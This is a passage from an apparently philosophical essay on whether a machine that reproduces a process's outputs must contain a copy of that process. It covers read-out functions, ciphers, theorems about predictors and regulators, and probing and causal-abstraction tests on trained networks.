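The counting is unnecessary. Krumm and Müller introduce the argument as one about pairs of configurations that *T* reaches, but *T* never reaches those with a flipped digit. A configuration includes the input tape, which *T* cannot change, so if *T* has halted with *x*ₙ on that tape, its configuration must be *c*ₙ. The clock's read-out returns only configurations that *T* reaches, so no clock configuration represents the flipped ones at any distance.

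If configurations that never occur count, a designer can repair the cheating read-out. The designer has the clock write its marks in every second cell and leave the others blank. The new read-out runs *T* for as many steps as there are marks, then treats any symbols in the other cells as corrections to the result. Some of these cells can stand for corrections to the state and the head positions. The clock never writes a correction, so on every real run the read-out returns exactly *T*'s configurations. But every small change to *T*'s configuration now corresponds to a clock configuration with equally small corrections.

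This read-out is therefore structure-preserving if closeness means Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. The clock again simulates every *T*. Krumm and Müller do not consider such a read-out, and their claim that the simplest version of the third attempt is safe from the clock holds only for the read-out they do consider. Chalmers's dial from the previous section similarly used a part of the object that never moves by itself.

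One could instead count only configurations that occur in some run. The corrections then make no difference, and the original cheating read-out fails in a simple case. A binary counter reaches 1 followed by twenty 0s, and later 11 followed by nineteen 0s. These numbers differ in one digit, but the counter takes over half a million increments to get from the first to the second, so the clock's tapes at those two points are at least that many marks apart.

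But the clock satisfies this version for any process that keeps a complete log. Suppose *T* marks a new cell at every step, in addition to its other work. Two of its configurations can be close only if they come from similar inputs and occur after a similar number of steps. The corresponding clock configurations are then close too, so the cheating read-out preserves structure even though the clock does none of *T*'s other work.

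### Ciphers that separate neighbours

The third attempt handles *U′* as intended. Ignoring the symbol under the head, *U′* stores 1011 as 1101 and 1111 as 1001. The two tapes differ in one digit both before and after encryption, because each key bit affects only its own cell. Encryption therefore never moves neighbouring tapes apart, and the decrypting read-out preserves structure however long it takes.

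Other codes do move neighbours apart. In their preprint, Krumm and Müller wondered whether a universal machine might "disperse" its simulation as well as encrypt it. *U′* only encrypts, but a machine can disperse without a key that is hard to compute. Suppose that a machine stores *T*'s tape unchanged if it contains an even number of 1s, and inverts every digit if it contains an odd number. It stores 1011 as 0100 and 1111 as 1111. Although the originals differ in only one digit, the stored versions differ in three. On a tape of 1,000 digits, changing one digit of the original would change 999 of the stored digits.

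An observer can undo this code by counting the 1s and inverting the tape if the count is odd. This works when the tape has an even number of digits, because inverting every digit then does not change whether the number of 1s is odd. The machine plainly contains a copy of *T*'s tape, yet this read-out is not structure-preserving by Hamming distance.

The block ciphers that protect ordinary computer data also spread each digit over many others. If each block has 128 digits, changing one digit of the original changes at most 128 stored digits. A generous definition of "close" could allow for that, but no fixed allowance is large enough if the block is the whole tape. A machine could also disperse the tape and then encrypt it with *U′*'s key. Its natural read-out would then be neither simple nor structure-preserving, although the machine would still go through every step of *T*.

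Hamming distance gives the wrong result even for Hennie's machine, Krumm and Müller's example of a well-behaved simulation, because changing a 0 to a 1 shifts the codes for all later cells.

| *T*'s tape | Hennie's code |
|---|---|
| 1011 | 1101011011 |
| 1111 | 11011011011 |

The codes differ in five cells, counting the extra one at the end. If a hundred 1s followed the changed symbol instead of two, the codes would differ in 201 cells. A distance that counted an insertion as a single change would make these codes neighbours again, but it would not do the same for the machine that inverts its tape.

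Krumm and Müller doubt that a modified Hamming distance is the best choice. They suggest "functional similarity", which might depend on the Turing machine in question, but do not define it. Calling two configurations of *U* similar whenever φ takes them to similar configurations of *T* would make the condition empty, because similarity would then depend on the read-out that the condition is supposed to test.

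One could instead call two configurations of a machine similar if the machine goes on to do similar things from them. The machine that inverts its tape then passes, because it behaves from 0100 and 1111 as *T* does from 1011 and 1111. But the clock keeps counting and outputs nothing, whichever configuration it starts from, so all its configurations are similar and it meets the condition almost trivially. To exclude the clock, one would also have to require that similar configurations of *U* represent similar configurations of *T*.

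If "similar things" means similar outputs, a machine that gets *T*'s outputs by an unrelated method may also satisfy the definition. The definition would then capture the reproduction of outputs instead of simulation, and the conjecture depends on that difference. Functional similarity must therefore take account of some internal steps without depending on how a machine arranges its tape.

### Three other definitions of simulation

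Other researchers have also had to define simulation. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) study when a continuous physical system can be said to run a Turing machine. In *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues (2023) look for a common theory of universal Turing machines and universal models in physics. Peter Gács, who works on reliable computation with faulty parts, decodes a machine's whole history rather than one configuration at a time. None of these definitions was designed for computational sourcehood, but we can apply them to the clock and to *U′*.

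| Definition | What it restricts | Does a clock simulate a universal machine? | Does *U′* simulate *T*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotler and Rezchikov | Decoding time, relative to the length of the decoded configuration | No | Yes, if the limit is loose enough |
| Gonda and colleagues | The maps that prepare the program and the input | No, because it has no output | Yes, but only outputs matter |
| Gács | The decoding applies to a whole history | Yes, unless one adds a further limit | Yes, without any decryption |

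Cotler and Rezchikov use a decoder that maps configurations of the simulating machine to configurations of the original. If a configuration of the simulating machine decodes to *s*, then after some number of steps the machine must reach a configuration that decodes to whatever follows *s* in the original. This has to hold for every *s*, not just for those in one run. They also limit the decoder's running time to some function of the length of the configuration it returns, whereas Krumm and Müller's limit depended on the size of the configuration the read-out receives.

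This difference excludes the clock in the most important case. Cotler and Rezchikov describe a machine that keeps a configuration *s* on its tape and adds a 1 at every step, together with a decoder that runs a universal machine from *s* for as many steps as there are 1s. Suppose the universal machine never leaves *s*. After a million ticks, the decoder still returns *s*, but takes about a million steps to do so, and this number grows with every tick. The length of *s* stays the same, so no function of that length can limit the decoder's time.

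They do not discuss encryption, but their definition can accommodate *U′*. If *T*'s work tape has *n* digits, decrypting it takes roughly 2²ⁿ steps, no matter how long *U′* has been running. A limit of about that many steps therefore allows the decryption and still rules out the clock as a simulator of a universal machine. No limit based on the size of *U′*'s own configuration could do both.

Cotler and Rezchikov mostly have much faster decoders in mind. They call a decoder optimal if it runs in time proportional to *n*, and they warn that if the decoder is as powerful as the original machine, we can't infer anything about the simulating machine's power. This matters less for sourcehood, which depends on whether *T*'s steps are present, not on how powerful *U′* is.

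Their definition still has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, the clock passes for some machines. If *T* marks a new cell at every step, its configuration after a million steps has at least a million symbols, which gives the decoder time to run *T* itself. Under the looser limit that *U′* needs, the clock would pass even if *T* only kept a binary count of its steps. Second, the definition excludes some genuine copies, because the decoder has to clear the tape it reads and so must visit every symbol there. In the earlier example, a machine alternates between two configurations and also counts its steps. The growing count eventually takes too long to clear, so the machine does not simulate its counterpart without a counter.

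For continuous systems, Cotler and Rezchikov add a robustness condition: a small error in the starting state must not change what the decoder returns. This differs from structure preservation, which requires each nearby configuration to have a nearby representative. They construct a smooth map of a disc that robustly simulates a universal machine, and prove that Axiom A systems, a large family of chaotic systems, cannot do so.

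Krumm and Müller suspected that the third attempt would need tools from category theory, the general mathematics of maps and how they combine. Gonda and colleagues use these tools, but to compare behaviour. In their framework, a "compiler" chooses a machine for each program, and a "context reduction" turns the program and the original input into an input for that machine. For an ordinary universal machine, the compiler always chooses the same *U*, and the context reduction combines a description of *T* with *x*. This setup is universal if *U*'s output on the combined input always matches *T*'s output on *x*.

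For Turing machines, the framework allows any computable maps that work for every program and input. The context reduction therefore cannot run *T* and pass the answer to a machine that prints its input, because the reduction would never finish when *T* does not halt. *U′* counts as universal, just as *U* does, because encryption doesn't change its outputs. A universal machine that finds its answers by an unrelated method also counts. What Gonda and colleagues call simulation is therefore reproduction, and their framework cannot show whether *U* contains a copy of *T*.

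Gács's approach removes the difficulty with encryption. *U′* must compute each new symbol before encrypting it, so every symbol appears unencrypted once. An observer who watches from the start, when *T*'s work tape is blank, can record each symbol as it appears and keep an up-to-date copy of the tape without computing a key bit or applying any of *T*'s rules. Krumm and Müller's read-outs cannot do this because they receive one configuration at a time and have no record of earlier ones.

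Reading whole histories would also help with Hashlife, because a read-out could reuse the steps by which the machine first computed a stored result. But this approach does not exclude the clock, because a read-out with access to every tick could still run *T* one step per tick. To exclude the clock, read-outs would have to be limited to copying and rearranging what the machine has already produced, and nobody has yet defined that limit exactly for all universal machines.

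## Proofs that some predictors must carry their target's structure

Krumm and Müller's conjecture is still open, but researchers in physics, cybernetics and machine learning have proved narrower results of a similar form. They show that a system that predicts or controls a process well enough must contain some of that process's structure. The more informative results apply only to systems that must be ready for many possible futures or tasks, a requirement the conjecture lacks.

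### What every optimal predictor must distinguish

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider an observer who watches a process emit one symbol after another and predicts the rest from the symbols so far. The process may be random, but its probabilities must not change over time. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

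past ~ past′ if and only if P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for all futures.

One example is a process that emits 1s only in blocks of even length. If the current block has an even number of 1s so far, including zero, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it has an odd number, the next symbol must be 1.

| Symbols since the last 0 | Causal state | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
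|---|---|---|
| none | even | 1/2 |
| 1 | odd | 1 |
| 11 | even | 1/2 |
| 111 | odd | 1 |

There are only two causal states, and the odd-even machine would track them if it returned to "even" at every 0.

A predictor that remembers only the last symbol does worse. After a 1, the count is equally likely to be odd or even, so this predictor's best forecast is a 3/4 probability of another 1. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin and none for a certain outcome. After a 1, this predictor has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, compared with an average of 0.5 bits for one that knows the causal state.

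Shalizi and Crutchfield's Refinement Lemma generalises this example. If a predictor does as well as one that remembers the entire past, each of its states lies within a single causal state. A state that contained pasts from two causal states would mix two different distributions of futures. The entropy of such a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the predictor would do worse than one that remembers the entire past. The lemma allows exceptions only for pasts with a total probability of zero, such as a past made up entirely of 1s.

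It follows that some map *g* takes the states of any optimal predictor to the causal states. For a predictor that keeps a full count of the 1s since the last 0, *g* replaces each count with "even" or "odd". Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that no optimal predictor needs less memory than the ε-machine, which tracks only the causal states and needs 0.92 bits on average in the example. Any optimal predictor that needs equally little memory has the same states, again apart from pasts with zero probability. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes the ε-machine as an exact solution to the problem of predicting with a minimal model.

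### Causal states and hidden states

Causal states describe what the past implies about the future, which may have little to do with how the process works inside. Suppose a machine alternates between a red coin and a blue coin, both fair, and reports only heads or tails. It has two hidden states, but every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one causal state and a perfect predictor can ignore the colours.

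A predictor may also need more states than the process has. Suppose a machine has two hidden modes, A and B. In A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or switches to B with equal probability. In B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine is now in A. After *n* further 1s, the probability that it is in B is *n*/(*n* + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that:

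| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of mode B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Each row is a different causal state, and the table has infinitely many rows. An optimal predictor must in effect count the 1s, although the machine that produces them never does. *Causal blankets* (2020) also cautions that unless the observer sees the whole system, causal states show only what best predicts the future, not necessarily what would happen if someone changed the system.

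The lemma also falls short of sourcehood because it places no limit on *g*, which can therefore do the computing. For example, a machine that only records every symbol has states that refine the causal states, but *g* then has to count the 1s. The clock machine has the same problem.

The lemma also assumes that the machine does not yet have the rest of its input. Suppose a machine reads the digits of 1011 one at a time, cannot go back, and has no information about when they will end. After each digit, it must be in different states for odd and even counts, because otherwise it would later give the same answer to two inputs that need different answers. The lemma does not apply to the machine that uses the odd-even rule from right to left, to Krumm and Müller's machines, or to the computer in the safe, because they all have the whole input before they start.

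### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about control instead of prediction. The state *S* of a system and the action *R* of a regulator together determine an outcome *Z*. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible. The paper's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

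Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes heats a room to 20 degrees and sometimes leaves it at 10. If it always produced whichever temperature was already more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so the original regulator cannot have been optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its action in a given state only if this makes no difference to the outcome. Without this variation, it has one action for each state, and this assignment of actions to states is the mapping *h*.

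Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Their title therefore overstates their result. A more serious problem is that their definition of a model requires very little. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that *h* may assign the same action to every state. Suppose *S* is the weather, *R* is the station a radio plays and *Z* is the sound in the room. A radio stuck on one station keeps the entropy of *Z* at its minimum, and it counts as a model of the weather under Conant and Ashby's definition.

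In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that just passed this state on as its action would also count as a model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Thobani concludes that the theorem is not evidence that agents need internal models, because the definition covers systems that don't use one. These criticisms seem to me decisive against the theorem as it stands, but they don't rule out better versions of it.

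Wentworth's own repair gives the regulator information in two stages. The regulator first sees some data and may keep a note about them. Later it learns which of many possible tasks it faces and must act on the note. Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer in the morning, and in the evening someone offers a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If the price is always 50 cents, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If any price is possible, the note must determine the exact probability, because a ticket at 65 cents is worth buying when the probability is 0.7 but not when it is 0.6. The shortest sufficient note contains only this probability. Wentworth proves more generally that the shortest sufficient note contains only the probability distribution over the system's states, if any two different distributions require different actions in at least one task. But such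 a note describes the system at one moment and need not include anything about how the system changes.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what counts as a model. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good, such as those where the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if some or all of these combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then treat each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. The belief remains true as both change. If the room never gets too hot or cold, even an agent with a single state counts as a good regulator, with the trivial belief that the temperature is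 in range. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and also that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) is closer to Krumm and Müller's setting, because it treats the world and the regulator as deterministic Turing machines that interact through shared tapes. But its theorems are probabilistic, while the 2023 conjecture concerns every universal machine.

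### Agents that must know how their environment works

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the current state and does not choose at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

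From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on its own success. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. The robot's goal is to push ten times and have the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes.

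| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than *r* |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than *r* |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than *r* |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most *r* |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most *r* |

A perfect agent changes its choice at *r* = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. With *N* pushes, the estimate is always within 1/*N* of the true probability. An agent with a failure rate of 10% must also switch at *r* = 3. At *r* = 2, for example, its choice must have at least a 0.9 × 0.617 = 0.555 chance of success, and the worse choice has only a 0.383 chance.

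The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. For *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 if *P* is 0.3. If *P* is 0.001, the maximum error is about 0.005, almost five times *P*. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next state need not have learned any of these probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work.

They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

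*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets, then pushes the door as required, succeeds half the time whatever the value of *P*. This is at least half the best possible chance, so a robot can have a failure rate of one half while knowing nothing about the door.

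Cifuentes also assumes the agent can handle a narrower range of goals. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only *n* goals, but each of these can combine very many sequences. With ten pushes, for example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes needs only goals that combine two sequences, and the error then shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

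An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment rather than the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an agent makes optimal decisions after each of a large set of known interventions. Suppose it carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2, and experimenters force the weather to stay dry with probability *q*. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.5, the chance of rain at that point is 0.2, which is half the natural chance, so the natural chance is 0.4. With enough such interventions, one can also work out which variables cause which. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the error in these estimates grows in proportion to its loss.

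Richens and Everitt prove this for almost all decision tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. Their agents must know more than those in the later theorem, because an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

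### How much each proof forces

Richens and colleagues' theorem is much harder to dismiss than Conant and Ashby's, because the estimates have to match the real environment. The recovery method does some calculation, but it would get no information from an agent whose choices were unrelated to the door, whereas the clock's read-out works equally well with a bare counter.

But "contain" has a weak meaning here. A printed list of the better choice for each *r* contains the probability 0.3, because its entries change at 3. Someone can look up one entry without simulating ten pushes of the door, and that entry alone does not reveal the probability. The model is spread over the agent's answers to many questions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

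| Result | What the system must do | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shalizi and Crutchfield | Predict the whole future as well as possible | A partition of pasts at least as fine as the causal states |
| Conant and Ashby | Keep outcomes as uniform as possible, without needless variation | A mapping from the system's states to actions, possibly constant |
| Wentworth | Do well at any of many later tasks, with the shortest possible note | The probabilities of the system's current states |
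| Virgo and colleagues | Stay within a set of good states | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to it, possibly trivial |
| Richens and Everitt | Decide well after many known interventions | A recoverable causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve many goals of several steps | Recoverable transition probabilities |
| Krumm and Müller's conjecture (unproved) | Give the same outputs on most inputs | An image of every configuration, in order |

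A transition model comes closest to what the conjecture requires, because anyone who has one could simulate the environment step by step. None of the theorems shows that the agent runs such a simulation. Causal states form a sequence, and experimenters can look for them in trained networks, but the sequence may leave out most of what happens inside the process.

Suppose a machine had to take John's place at breakfast and respond as he would to anything that happened. It would have to distinguish any two pasts that would lead him to respond differently, by the reasoning behind the Refinement Lemma. His memory of his wife would make such a difference, because a visitor might ask about her. The computer in the safe only has to name one breakfast, so this argument doesn't show that it must keep the memory. Even the machine at the table would not need to copy John's configurations. If two brains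 would respond identically to everything, their pasts belong to the same causal state, however differently the brains work.

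## Testing whether a trained network runs the process it imitates

Nobody appears to have applied computational sourcehood to a trained neural network. Krumm and Müller wrote about Turing machines, and Clech described their analysis in the same terms in September 2026. Azadi mentions artificial intelligence only to assert that any sourcehood people attribute to it is "merely a structural simulation of agency". The test that follows therefore extends Krumm and Müller's idea, using methods developed to find out how networks arrive at their answers.

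A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match a set of examples, but doesn't specify how the network should produce them. Researchers can therefore train a network on the outputs of a known process and then check whether it now contains a copy of that process. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that researchers can record and alter what happens inside such a network almost without limit, which they cannot do with a brain.

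The conjecture concerns exact reproduction, but a network usually matches its target only approximately, and researchers can test only a small sample of inputs. A network that is right 99% of the time might contain a slightly faulty copy of the process or use another method that fails the other 1% of the time. An experiment on a network therefore can't prove or refute the conjecture, but it can reveal a method that someone can then write down exactly. An exact alternative counts against the sourcehood of the original process. Finding a copy of the process in the network is weaker evidence for the process's sourcehood, because training explores only some of the possible methods.

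### Two ways to find a parity

When the odd-even machine reads the input 10110100, its states after each of the eight symbols are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even and even, so its output is 0. Another method gets the same output by combining neighbouring blocks in pairs. A combined block is odd if exactly one of its halves is odd.

| Round | Blocks and their parities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 odd, 11 even, 01 odd, 00 even |
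| 2 | 1011 odd, 0100 odd |
| 3 | 10110100 even |

The first block in each successive round gives the odd-even machine's state after 2, 4 and then 8 symbols. The pairwise method never computes the states after 3, 5, 6 or 7 symbols. It also computes things that the odd-even machine doesn't, such as the parity of 0100, which shows whether those four symbols would change the state, whatever the state was before them.

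A read-out function could supply a missing state. For example, it could compute the state after three symbols by combining the parity of the first pair with the third symbol, and return "even". But it would then be applying the odd-even rule itself, as the clock machine's read-out does.

For these eight symbols, the pairwise method makes seven combinations and the odd-even machine takes eight steps, so the pairwise method saves almost no time if it makes one combination at a time. It is faster when all the combinations in a round happen at once. With 1,024 symbols, it then takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Many networks can work in parallel like this, which makes training more likely to find the pairwise method.

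### Designing the test

A test for copies could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a process whose states are known and whose outputs at least one other exact method can produce, to check that the test can tell the two apart.
2. Train several networks on the final outputs alone. If the training examples include intermediate states, a network has to produce those states however it works.
3. Look for the process's states in the activations.
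4. Change the activations that seem to represent a state, and check whether the output changes as it would in the original process.
5. Try inputs unlike those in training, such as longer strings or strings with far more 1s.

In the fourth step, changing the state after six symbols is more informative than changing the state after four. Both methods for 10110100 use the parity of the first four symbols, so changing it would change the answer either way. A network that copies the odd-even machine also records the state after six symbols, and changing that record should reverse its answer, but a pairwise network has no such record.

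### Probes that compute the answer

Researchers look for states in a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from them. A probe is a read-out function learned from examples, so it may compute the quantity itself, even if the network doesn't. For example, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the parity of six symbols even if the network only passes those symbols on.

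In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns these labels, its success on the real ones shows little about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as controlling for how much a probe can memorise.

But a probe too small to learn the control task might still compute the parity itself. Learning random labels for the 64 strings of six symbols means storing 64 answers, while parity needs only a short rule. Training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights can catch this, because such a network passes on information about its input but has learned nothing. This is the counterpart of replacing a supposed simulator with a machine that only stores its input and counts steps.

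A simpler probe reduces the risk. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above some threshold. It can't compute the parity of even two raw symbols, because its totals for 00 and 11 must add up to the same number as its totals for 01 and 10, so the first two can't both be below the threshold while the other two are above it. If a linear probe finds the parity from a network's activations, the network must have already computed part of it, though a random network may also do this by accident.

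According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how complex a probe may be. Whatever its complexity, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations. The theory of causal abstraction states what should happen if the network really runs a given algorithm. It describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable has a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces such a rule, for example by holding the variable at a chosen value. In Geiger and colleagues' notation, the algorithm *H* matches the network *L* if

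τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

for every permitted intervention *i* on the network. Here ω finds the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as changing the algorithm and running it.

Their main example is a circuit with four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. On the input 1011, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the output is 0. The output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so this circuit uses the pairwise method for four symbols, with the odd-even machine's outputs reversed.

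Researchers often intervene on a trained network by copying activations from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose they want to test whether a network running on 10110100 uses the parity of the input's second half. They also run the network on 00110101 and copy the activations that seem to represent that parity into the first run.

| Run | First half | Second half | Output |
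|---|---|---|---|
| 10110100 | odd | odd | 0 |
| 00110101 | even | even | 0 |
| First run, with the second half's parity from the second | odd | even | 1, if the network uses the pairwise method |

Neither original run outputs 1, so the network cannot pass this trial by repeating either answer. The network's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which it gives the algorithm's answer.

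Training rarely gives each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a network learned to compare two pairs of objects. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they found the variables after rotating the space of activations, a linear change of coordinates. The 2025 paper therefore defines implementation as "abstraction-under-translation", which allows one to redescribe the activations with a reversible map before grouping the new variables. The definition depends on which maps are allowed, as Krumm and Müller's depends on the set *S* of read-out functions.

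A second circuit shows that a map can add a computation the circuit doesn't perform. One of its components checks whether the first two inputs match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No component checks whether the last two match, but an observer can infer it from the other two results. A reversible map that makes this inference turns the second circuit into the first. Making the second circuit behave as though its first pair matched requires fixing the first component at "match" and rewiring the other to use only the last two inputs.

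Geiger and colleagues accept that many people would deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm. They are still willing to call it an implementation in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone predict and control what the circuit does. They think people are reluctant because they feel the algorithm is not a good *explanation* of the circuit. Sourcehood, though, depends on whether the steps occur in the circuit, and the comparison of the last two inputs occurs only in the observer's reasoning.

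### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction is nearly empty if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
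- the network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that other inputs, or other interventions of this kind, can produce. No layer loses information about the input, so a complicated enough map can recover what the algorithm would have computed by that point. Every layer can also lead to every output, so after an interchange the map can supply activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. Under these assumptions, a single parity network would match both the odd-even machine and the pairwise method perfectly, although only the odd-even machine has a state after six symbols.

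The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, the network had to decide who receives something in sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 and 410 million learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover untrained models, since they do not solve the task.

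Linear maps distinguished better between models, coming close to a perfect match only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

The non-linear maps did not match every algorithm. In a smaller network that compared two pairs of vectors, accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the vector did seem to be present in the activations.

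Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because it would miss a genuine copy stored in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no linear map separates the two. Similarly, allowing only simple read-outs misses the encrypted copies in Krumm and Müller's machine *U′*.

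Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a proposed algorithm by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child who has compared pairs of shapes and faces uses the general method, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues found support for this approach when their non-linear map had low accuracy on test sentences containing only names that had not occurred in training.

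Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs shows whether it has memorised answers, but not whether it has learned to compute them itself. For example, a map that computed parity by applying the odd-even rule to stored symbols would still work on strings it had never seen. A convincing test therefore needs both unfamiliar inputs and a comparison with an untrained network.

### Shortcuts that training finds

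Research on simple machines had already shown that networks can often imitate a process without copying it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel, and each layer lets a position collect information from others. It typically has far fewer layers than its input has symbols.

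Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can give the correct states of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The proof generalises the pairwise method. Each symbol has a table listing the next state for every possible current state. For the odd-even machine, the table for 1 swaps the two states and the table for 0 leaves them unchanged. Combining two neighbouring tables gives one table for both symbols, and the network keeps combining tables until one covers the whole input.

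They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network gave more than 99% correct answers on new strings of the same kind. It could not have memorised the answers, because training used at most a million strings, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length even with only two symbols. However, training was unstable, and these results are from the best of 20 attempts.

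For parity, the theory also allows a single-layer method in which the network adds up all the 1s at once and then determines whether the total is odd. The trained networks' mistakes suggest that they did something similar. Accuracy fell when the test strings contained unusually many or few 1s, even though their length was unchanged. This shouldn't affect a network that only tracks "odd" and "even", but a network that counts may not have learned whether a total it has rarely seen is odd.

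Liu and colleagues looked directly at the trained networks on a different task, which involves an automaton that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays where it is if a wall blocks it. In theory, a network can find the last time the automaton was at a wall and add up the moves since then, ignoring all earlier moves. Some parts of the trained networks picked out the positions where the automaton was at a wall. Liu and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration and do not claim that the networks follow their constructions in general.

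The theorem matters more for computational sourcehood than the experiments do, because the pairwise method is exact. Liu and colleagues do not discuss sourcehood, but their method applies to any process with a fixed amount of memory. For a brain model with *n* bits of memory, each table would need 2ⁿ entries, so the method is useless in practice. However, Krumm and Müller's conjecture applies regardless of the resources an alternative needs, so even one this large counts.

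They could reply that tables covering every possible brain state must also contain John's actual ones. The tables do contain them, but among countless others and not in the order in which he has them. To pick them out, a read-out would have to look up John's first state to find the next one, look that up in turn, and so on, and it would then be running the process itself. If the conjecture excludes such read-outs, as it must to exclude the clock, it is hard to see how any process with fixed memory and a long run could have computational sourcehood. One solution would be to limit, after all, the computing resources a reproduction can use.

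### Following permutations through the layers

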